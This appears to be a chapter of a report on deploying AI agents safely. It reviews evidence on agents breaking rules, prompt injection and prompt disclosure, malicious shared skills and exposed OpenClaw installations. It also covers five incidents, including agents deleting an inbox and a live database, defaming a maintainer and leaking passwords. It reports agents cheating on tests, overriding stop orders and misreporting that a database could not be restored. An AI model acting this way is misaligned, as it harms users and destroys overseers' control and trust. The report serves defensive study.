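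Gray Swan compares models, not prompts, so its figures don't measure how much a written prohibition would lower each rate. Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a prohibition alone doesn't eliminate cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Every task in its cybersecurity tests had clear rules, but all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around them. Some did so by taking explicitly forbidden actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

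### The same rule when agents work together

An agent that usually follows a rule when working alone may break it when it can see other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Every prompt forbade special code to get past the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified.

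Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule against cheating. In teams, 33% broke it in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system labels a submission "accepted" when the code passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included this sentence, while agents in a team with no earlier work to look at cheated in 4 of 68 without it. The sentence weakened an explicit prohibition because it defined success, although it didn't permit cheating.

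Examples of cheating weakened the rule further. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the shared record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right: agents take the "accepted" label as permission, and the teammate's code shows them a method that gets past the test.

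Restating the rule at the right moment greatly reduced cheating. When a record contained a cheat without a label, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but only 18 of 84 did after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. The warning named the faulty test and repeated a rule already in every agent's prompt. Once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. A note from an honest agent had almost no effect when it appeared in the shared record instead of the chat.

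Results again varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Results also varied by task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

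All the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not complete, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other work. Still, a builder who tested this agent alone would have measured a violation rate of 7% and had no reason to expect 94%. Suppose Maria runs several refund agents that can all read a log of past cases. If one pays $140 without approval and the log lists the case as "resolved", the next agent may follow its example. To see whether this happens, she would have to test her agents with access to such a log.

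### Which rules can stay in the prompt

Maria's line "Don't discuss other customers' orders" is the kind of rule that works fairly well in a prompt, because it names a specific action to avoid. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, similar wording prevented between a fifth and three quarters of violations, and it takes almost no effort to add. It is less clear that "Be friendly" helps, because the agent might be just as friendly without it. Maria would have to run the agent without the line to find out. The career agent's scripted request for challenges, for example, changed nothing.

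Whether the remaining violations are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If the agent writes three sentences instead of two in a quarter of its emails, nobody is harmed. If it wrongly refunds $90 in one case out of 200, the shop loses an average of 45 cents per case, which may be less than paying a person to check every case.

Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake can't be undone. Suppose an agent tidies the shop's files once a week and has a 0.8% chance each time of deleting something irreplaceable. That figure is the best score in Gray Swan's tracker, used here only as an example. If the risk is the same and independent each week, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.992⁵², or about 34%.

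To bring the yearly risk below 1%, the weekly risk must be at most about one in 5,200. Even if the agent made no mistakes in 300 realistic test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at the 95% confidence level), which would mean a 41% chance of a loss within a year. Maria would need about 15,500 test runs without a mistake to show that the risk is low enough, and she would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. It is much easier to make the deletion reversible, or to use an enforced rule that keeps the agent from deleting those files at all.

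## What security measurements show about exposed agents

An agent that makes few mistakes with honest customers may still be vulnerable to people who want to misuse it. An agent's exposure is the data, credentials and powers that an outsider could reach or misuse through it. A builder can estimate exposure by asking what the agent can read, what it can do, and whose text can reach it.

Maria's refund agent can read every order, because `read_orders` accepts any order number. It can also email any address and pay refunds. If the limit is in the code, refunds above $100 per order need her approval. Anyone who knows the shop's email address can send text to the model, so a stranger might obtain another customer's address or a refund for a lamp that never broke. The limit would cap the loss from such a refund, but it wouldn't protect the address. The same access would be much less risky if only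 Maria could write to the agent and the order records contained nobody else's text.

### Prompt injection and prompt disclosure

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a direct attack as a user's attempt to override the instructions of the builder or the model's developer. In an indirect attack, instructions in third-party content, such as a web page or a supplier's invoice, lead the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. The user may never see these instructions. The distinction is unclear for Maria's agent, because a stranger's email is both the request and the outside content.

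Prompt disclosure happens when an agent reveals its system prompt to someone the builder didn't want to see it. This may be harmless, since most of Maria's prompt only repeats the shop's returns policy. But a fraudster who learned about the $100 limit would know to claim $95, and a password in the prompt would no longer be secret. Disclosure also lets a competitor copy an agent whose main value is its instructions.

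### Custom GPTs that revealed their instructions

For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues drew a 5% random sample from a catalogue of 349,000 custom GPTs and found 14,904 still available. They then used a program to send GPTs prepared requests that tested for seven weaknesses. Although the abstract gives the impression that the team tested all 14,904, the counts by category add up to only about 4,650. Of these, 4,318 (92.9%) revealed their instructions. The researchers cite an earlier study of more than 7,000 GPTs that found a rate of nearly 90%.

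This study showed that disclosure occurred, but not that any harm followed. The GPTs whose models the researchers asked about dated from November 2023 to January 2024, so newer agents may have a lower disclosure rate.

The other six tests checked whether users could get prohibited content from a GPT, such as a phishing email, which 91.2% of GPTs wrote. This is misuse by the GPT's own user and doesn't give an outsider access to anyone's data. The researchers concluded that more than 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection, but that figure combines both kinds of weakness, so it doesn't measure exposure.

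### Flaws in shared skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with program code, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short skills and those no longer available. Their software searched each skill for 14 risky patterns, and a language model then judged the suspicious ones. In total, 26.1% had at least one risky pattern:

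| Most serious pattern | Share of skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, or code that collects passwords |
| Medium severity | 8.1% | Code that sends data to a fixed outside address |
| Low severity | 12.8% | More permissions than the task requires |

About half of the flagged skills therefore had only minor problems. Patterns that could leak data were the most common type (13.3% of skills), and prompt injection was the rarest (0.7%, or 209 skills). The researchers note that manipulative wording is hard to detect, so the real share may be higher.

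A high risk rating doesn't prove that a skill's author meant harm, because a legitimate backup tool may need to read the same files as a malicious one. When the researchers reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. They also ran 25 skills that their software had flagged with high confidence, and 72% behaved in an exploitable way. One backup skill with 2,847 downloads secretly sent users' passwords and keys to an outside server. The study doesn't establish how many people lost anything as a result.

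In a test on 200 skills that experts had labelled, 13% of the software's warnings were false alarms, and it missed 17% of the flawed skills. Half of the false alarms were about legitimate security tools. The analysis also left out 7,353 skills that had disappeared from their original source, and these may have included many of the worst ones.

The security company Koi reported 341 malicious OpenClaw skills in early 2026, in a post listed by the SANS Internet Storm Center. This count isn't directly comparable with the 23, because Koi was looking for malicious skills on a different platform.

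### OpenClaw installations open to the internet

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can control it through a web page that should normally be reachable only from the owner's computer. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 installations whose control page was visible to anyone on 31 January 2026. Censys found them by searching for the page's title and didn't try to get in. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) notes that most still required an access token. A stranger could find these agents, but usually couldn't control them without a token or a flaw in the software.

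SecurityScorecard, another security company, found 40,214 exposed installations soon afterwards and judged 63% of those it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Techzine reports that most were running versions older than the 29 January release that fixed the known flaws. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches. This is the closest the scans come to showing harm, but it doesn't mean that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

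Later counts differ widely. SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 installations in February, while Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. The website longform.social attributes the gap to differences in timing and method. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports from late March of about 500,000 installations, of which more than 15,000 were directly exploitable. The number of exploitable installations is much more useful for estimating danger, since an installation can be visible and still well protected.

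The sources also disagree about whether owners or the default settings exposed these installations. According to Censys, OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, so owners must have opened the installations themselves. SecurityScorecard, as quoted by Techzine, found that the default setting accepts connections from anywhere. The two companies may have examined different versions or installation methods. *ASTELD* mentions that Docker, a common packaging tool, can expose the control page if the owner configures it wrongly.

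### Competitions to attack agents

A scan can find an open control page, but somebody has to attack an agent to find out whether it will obey a hostile email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents based on 22 models. The competition covered 44 scenarios, and the agents had simulated tools and explicit policies. An attack succeeded if the agent broke its policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

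Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of violation it faced. The organisers also calculated success per session, which could include several messages to the agent. By this measure, 27.1% of indirect attacks and 5.7% of direct attacks succeeded. This may be because models are better at resisting a pushy user than at ignoring an instruction in a document they have to read.

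*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with stricter rules. An attack usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools such as shop or bank functions, as Maria's does, were more vulnerable (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

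These conditions made attacks easier in one way than they would be in real life. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, while someone who writes to Harbour Lamps doesn't know what tools its agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message.

But when OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the same competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The upper bound may therefore hold for the attackers in the competition, but not for everyone with access to similar software.

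### Injection rates for newer models

AI companies now publish injection rates in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These are some of the results from 2026:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no extra safeguards | 31.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | None in 129 scenarios |
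| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-attack test | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect-attack test | 0.21% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, those for Opus 5 from The Decoder, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate for GPT-6 Sol follows from the 97.13% robustness that Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

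OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank their models against each other. But both companies improved quickly. Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. On a separate test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

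Even the best of these results leave some risk. If Opus 5's 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level). OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks both to train its models and to test them, so an attacker with different methods may succeed more often. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in finding such attacks, says in *PromptArmor's FrontierBreach* that its benchmark produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

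### From one attempt to a deployed agent

The risk to an agent depends on how often it is attacked as well as how often each attempt succeeds. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a small shop that receives five hostile emails a year would expect one successful attack every 40 years, while a large retailer that receives 10,000 would expect 50 a year with the same model and prompt. None of these studies measured how often real agents are attacked, so a builder can't read the risk directly from their success rates.

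An attacker can also keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, and the last column gives the rates we would expect if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
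| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some agents' tasks are much easier to attack than others. Across about 12,000 attempts in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios but never in the other 24. A builder can't tell from an average which group an agent belongs to.

How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded against 78.6% of their targets. With extra safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding setting, attacks on the same model never succeeded.

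An attack's original success rate doesn't predict how often it will work again after it has succeeded once. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a successful attack should need only a couple of tries against the next shop that uses the same model in a similar way.

The damage from a successful prompt injection depends on what the agent can read and do, so a model that is more often compromised but has narrow permissions may be safer to deploy than a more resistant model with broad permissions.

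### Do agents only inherit existing access risks?

One could argue that these risks are not new, because an agent is only as dangerous as the access people give it. A stolen email password is harmful whether or not an agent uses it. Many of the weaknesses in these studies are ordinary faults, such as open ports, outdated software, leaked keys and excessive permissions. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that could give an attacker the agent's access token and then full control of the agent, because the software connected to an outside address without the user's approval. Conventional web software can have the same kind of flaw. Liu and colleagues also compare their 26.1% with early studies of browser extensions, about a quarter of which requested dangerous permissions.

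Most of the problems in the published counts are ordinary faults, partly because these are easier to count. The OpenClaw scans measured only such faults, and prompt injection appeared in fewer than 3% of the skills that Liu and colleagues flagged. A scanner can detect an open port remotely, but any agent that reads outside text may be open to injection even if its owner has configured everything correctly. The scans also miss most of the unsanctioned agents inside company networks.

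In each scenario, Dziemian and colleagues gave every model the same tools, data and permissions. If inherited access explained all the risk, the models should have done about equally badly, but their failure rates differed by a factor of 17. A conventional refund form may also have as much access to the shop's payments as Maria's agent does, but it keeps instructions and data apart, so a customer's complaint can't change the refund rule unless the code has a bug.

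The argument is therefore right about how much an attacker can take, but it mistakes the method. Prompt injection lets an attacker use the agent's legitimate access against its owner without stealing a password. This can also be harder to notice. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SecurityScorecard warns that malicious activity by an OpenClaw agent can look normal because the agent has permission to do what it does.

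Human employees can also fall for fraudulent emails, but they may not all fall for the same one, whereas copies of an agent share the same weaknesses.

### One weakness in many agents

Builders who copy a prompt template or install a popular skill also copy its mistakes. If a template for refund agents lets the agent look up any order, every shop that uses it will be exposed in the same way as Maria's. Copying is very common among skills. Liu and colleagues collected 54,980 scripts and removed 34,956 as duplicates of code in other skills, although some of these may come from skills listed on both marketplaces. SecurityScorecard found exposed OpenClaw installations concentrated at large hosting companies, which suggests that many owners had reused the same insecure setup.

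A skill can also become dangerous after people have checked it. Some skills download code each time they run, and others accept any new version of the outside software they depend on. Whoever controls that code or software can change what the skill does for all its users at once, without changing the text people checked.

The most widely shared component is usually the model. In the competition with 13 models, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were especially easy to reuse. These 44 attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Switching to another provider may therefore give little protection against an attack that works on a strong model.

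Sharing a skill changes the pattern of losses even if it doesn't change the average. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, about 10 shops will have one in a typical year. If all the shops depend on one skill, and it is the only source of risk, there will usually be no breaches, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 shops will have one at once. The average is 10 breaches a year in both cases, but several years without a breach don't show that a shared skill is safe.

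One fix to a shared component can protect everyone who uses it, but they have to install it, and most owners of the exposed OpenClaw installations that SecurityScorecard identified had not done so.

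## What incident reports show

Agents can also do damage when nobody attacks them. In five widely reported incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent or chatbot caused harm when an instruction failed, had changed or was missing. Reports of such incidents contain details that experiments lack, such as what an owner typed in ordinary use and what happened next. But many rely on one person's account or the agent's own output, so the cause is often less certain than the damage.

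### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta according to Fortune (2026), asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts, which include a screenshot of the agent's commands. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was to trash every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep.

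At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept executing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a later message in which the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Yue may have been able to recover them, since Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days.

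According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost her instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which supports her explanation. She had also given the instruction in the conversation, where compaction did the most damage in Chen's experiments.

Compaction explains other details less well. When Yue confronted the agent, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If the agent had lost the instruction, it could not have remembered it during the deletions, though it may have found it afterwards in a saved record of the chat or guessed it from her complaint. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she ordered it to stop, because those orders were new. The software may have held her messages back until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and continued regardless.

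A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already deleted all the instructions of this kind she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the screenshot shows only messages and commands, not the compaction summary that would show whether her instruction was left out.

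### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), a series of four blog posts, describes what followed. The agent published an article of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping, and linked to it under the closed proposal. Willison's post of the same title (2026) quotes the agent's comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent later published an apology. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

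The proposal, the comment and the article are all public, but the records don't show who decided to write the article. Shambaugh analysed the account's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib keeps its code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack article eight hours in. This pattern suggests software was running the account, but the agent's owner could still have sent it a message during that time.

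The agent's builder came forward anonymously about a week later. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it often. When it reported a comment from another developer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After it was published, they told the agent only to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that it remains unclear why they left it running for six more days.

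The builder also published the agent's `SOUL.md`, and several lines could have encouraged the attack. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, "call things out" and champion free speech. Another line reads, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." A model could easily treat a rejected proposal as bullying. The file's "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole", then covers private information, and then continues, "Everything else is fair game." The opening words arguably forbade the article, but they are as vague as the career agent's rule about praise.

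The file's wording doesn't fully explain the attack. Nothing in it mentions investigating or naming people who reject the agent's code, and Shambaugh reports no other attacks by this agent, although it continued to propose changes to other projects. The builder's other instructions, which told the agent to write on its own website and let it reply without asking first, probably mattered at least as much. An agent with the same personality but no blog might have left a rude comment instead.

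It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines. According to Shambaugh, OpenClaw's default `SOUL.md` already encourages the agent to have opinions and be resourceful, and ends with an invitation to update the file. The spelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests a human author, while other lines read more like a model's. The builder doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. An edit history would help show who wrote them.

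Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the builder directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are personal estimates by the target of the attack, but the posts give evidence for and against each possibility. For example, the builder is anonymous and could have invented the published file. The builder also says they switched between models from several companies, so outsiders can't tell which one wrote the article. To measure the effect of the wording, researchers would have to test a model on many rejected proposals, with and without the combative lines in its instructions.

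### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

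The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database, but the function worked and he recovered the data. Some later retellings describe the loss as permanent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The deletion is better established than most of what happened to Yue's inbox because both the customer and the company describe it.

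The reason is much less certain. The agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". Its account of the empty results may be accurate, but it isn't evidence of anything like panic inside the model.

The agent appears to have disregarded the freeze, which Lemkin had stated more than once, but it is unclear from the posts whether the instruction was still in the model's input when the agent ran the command. The model may also have treated the command as a database repair that a code freeze didn't cover. That would be a poor reading of an instruction to ask before any change, but a different failure from ignoring it.

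### Edits to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers publicly on the social network X when users tag it. It does less on its own than Maria's refund agent, but its system prompt also sets much of its manner and many of its limits.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then started publishing its prompts on GitHub, so outsiders can date many of its later edits.

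On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The company had tested versions of the instructions and identified three passages as responsible. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, they led Grok to match the tone of extremist posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

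Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, quote several edits that xAI made to the published prompt over the following week:

| Date | Edit | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Removed | Don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| 12 July | Added | Politically incorrect responses are allowed if well substantiated, and so are "fair and rational criticisms" |
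| 15 July | Removed | Use dry humour, and vulgarity is acceptable |
| 15 July | Added | Don't base answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" |

The last edit addressed a separate problem. When users asked for Grok's opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Neumann and colleagues link the July hate speech to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

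On 12 July, xAI restored much of what it had removed from the prompt three days earlier, which suggests that the company didn't think this permission alone had caused the hate speech. xAI's tests are the best evidence of cause in any of the five incidents, because the company changed the instructions and observed the effect. But blaming a line in a prompt is also more convenient for a company than blaming its model. If a few sentences about tone were enough to produce antisemitic posts, the model may have had a weakness that another model would not share.

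The system prompt is part of every request, so an edit takes effect on each user's next request, without retraining or a download. If Maria's agent handled 2,000 requests a day, a bad sentence left in its prompt for 16 hours would be in about 1,300 requests. This speed also helps with repairs. Neumann and colleagues note that OpenAI used prompt edits to quickly reduce GPT-4o's excessive flattery.

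### A missing configuration file

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article of 22 November, reports that an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant then read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are settings available to a computer's programs, and they often include passwords and access keys.

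The article's title describes the events a little differently, mentioning production passwords, human-resources tokens, and an assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. These may be parts of one incident or several.

The origin of the story is also uncertain. TechRadar tagged the article "NordLayer AI Scout", and NordLayer sells network security to businesses, so the account may come from the company's research or marketing, though the tag alone doesn't prove it. Udinmwen writes that the assistant confessed to the leak, so part of the evidence is again an agent's own account.

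The word "leaked" could mean several things here. If the model runs on another company's servers, any password the assistant reads has left the computer, even if the assistant never repeats it. The leak would be much more serious if the assistant had published the password or written it into shared code.

If the report is accurate, the most likely cause is a missing instruction. The assistant had an ordinary goal and looked for its settings in a place that also held secrets. A programmer might look there too, but probably wouldn't copy all the secrets. But according to the article, agents also lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A warning given in one session doesn't reach the next unless a file or the software carries it over, so an owner may believe a rule is in force when the agent has never received it.

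### How the five failures differ

| Incident | Likely failure | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Instruction lost | The workflow had worked on a small inbox | The agent also continued after new orders to stop |
| MJ Rathbun | Instruction interpreted loosely | The published `SOUL.md` | The builder may have directed the attack |
| Replit | Instruction disregarded | Accounts by the customer and the company | The freeze may not have been in the model's input |
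| Grok | Instruction changed by its owner | xAI's tests and dated edits | The model may share the blame |
| Configuration file | Instruction absent | A press report | The original source is unclear |

A builder who misjudges the cause of a failure may fix the wrong thing. If compaction removed Yue's instruction, a more obedient model would have done no better. If Replit's agent had the freeze instruction in its input and ignored it, keeping a better record of the conversation would not have helped. Grok seems to have followed its new instructions closely, so the owner's mistake was to release them without enough testing.

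Builders also need different tests to find each problem. A test inbox large enough to trigger compaction could have revealed Yue's problem, but no number of runs on the small one would have. Rathbun's behaviour might have appeared only after someone rejected its work. Finding a fault like Replit's may take many runs, because an agent can respect a freeze nine times and break it on the tenth.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, attributes most damage by agents to unstated limits. It argues that people automatically weigh a goal against such limits, whereas an agent pursues the goal past "a line the agent was never told about". This explanation fits the configuration-file incident and the vague clean-up requests that Jones and colleagues studied, but not the cases of Yue and Lemkin, who had both stated the limit.

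### Why incidents don't show how often agents fail

Cyera found 27 publicly reported cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December. It collected 7,246 raw cases, used Claude Opus 4.7 to research and sort them, and had its own researchers review the results. Cyera links the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies. It sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

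These figures count reports, and calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often agents ran without trouble. Microsoft's count of active agents in its office software grew 15-fold in the year to March 2026. If reported incidents had grown by the same factor, the number of reports per agent would have stayed the same. Coding agents may have multiplied faster or slower than office agents, and journalists are probably more likely to cover accidents since OpenClaw's release.

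News reports rarely cover uneventful runs, and owners can also draw the wrong conclusion from them. Yue admitted to being overconfident because the workflow had succeeded on the test inbox for weeks. If that meant 20 successful runs, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level), even if the real inbox had been identical to the test one.

Reported incidents are also unrepresentative. Fortune describes Yue as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and much of the interest came from the irony that an alignment researcher had lost control of an agent. The same accident in an unknown person's inbox might never have reached the press. A refund agent's wrong $90 payment won't be reported if the shop doesn't notice it, and companies may prefer to keep quiet about the failures they do notice. Cyera's finding that damage is usually irreversible may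 partly reflect which incidents get reported, since people have less reason to report damage they can undo.

Several reports of one incident may not be independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says Yue's agent "reportedly tried to delete" emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says it deleted hundreds. The OECD entry labels its summary as AI-generated. Both entries ultimately depend on what Yue published, so they can't confirm it. Anyone who counts entries across databases may also count the incident twice.

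News coverage can add errors of its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about Rathbun because it contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations. Shambaugh suspects that the tool made them up because his website blocks AI programs. Smaller details can also change. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* attributes the rule about human contributors to GitHub, but Shambaugh describes it as matplotlib's own policy.

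An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is especially weak evidence of the cause. The model produces a plausible answer from the text available to it. If that text includes a log of its actions, the model may describe them correctly, but it has no record of the calculations that led to them. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the database, which was much easier to check than its claim to have panicked. Rathbun wrote in one comment that its owner had deployed it, but also that it had deployed itself.

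A builder can test such explanations by asking for the reason several times, each time in a fresh copy of the same conversation, and checking whether the answers agree. The builder can also accuse the agent of deleting a file that still exists. If it apologises for that too, its confession to a real deletion is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

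## What tests show about engineering remedies

A builder who has found the cause of a failure can rewrite the instructions, test the agent more thoroughly, enforce rules outside the model, or keep outside text away from the model that chooses actions. Each remedy takes the builder's time, requires money for extra model calls, or prevents the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. Researchers have measured these drawbacks mainly on coding agents and in simulated offices and banks, so the figures are only a rough guide for a refund agent.

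### Clearer instructions

Rewriting the text takes the least work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help coding agents fix bugs and add features. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had committed such files, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark whose projects had none. Four pairings of agent software and model did the tasks with and without a file:

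| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by a model | New tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Supplied by the developers | New tasks | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents following the files did extra work, running more tests and reading more of the project, but general overviews of a project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers write down only specific requirements that the project's documentation doesn't already cover.

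Success here meant passing software tests, but some instructions have other purposes. Maria's $100 limit, for example, is meant to prevent certain payments, and a study of completed tasks wouldn't measure whether it does.

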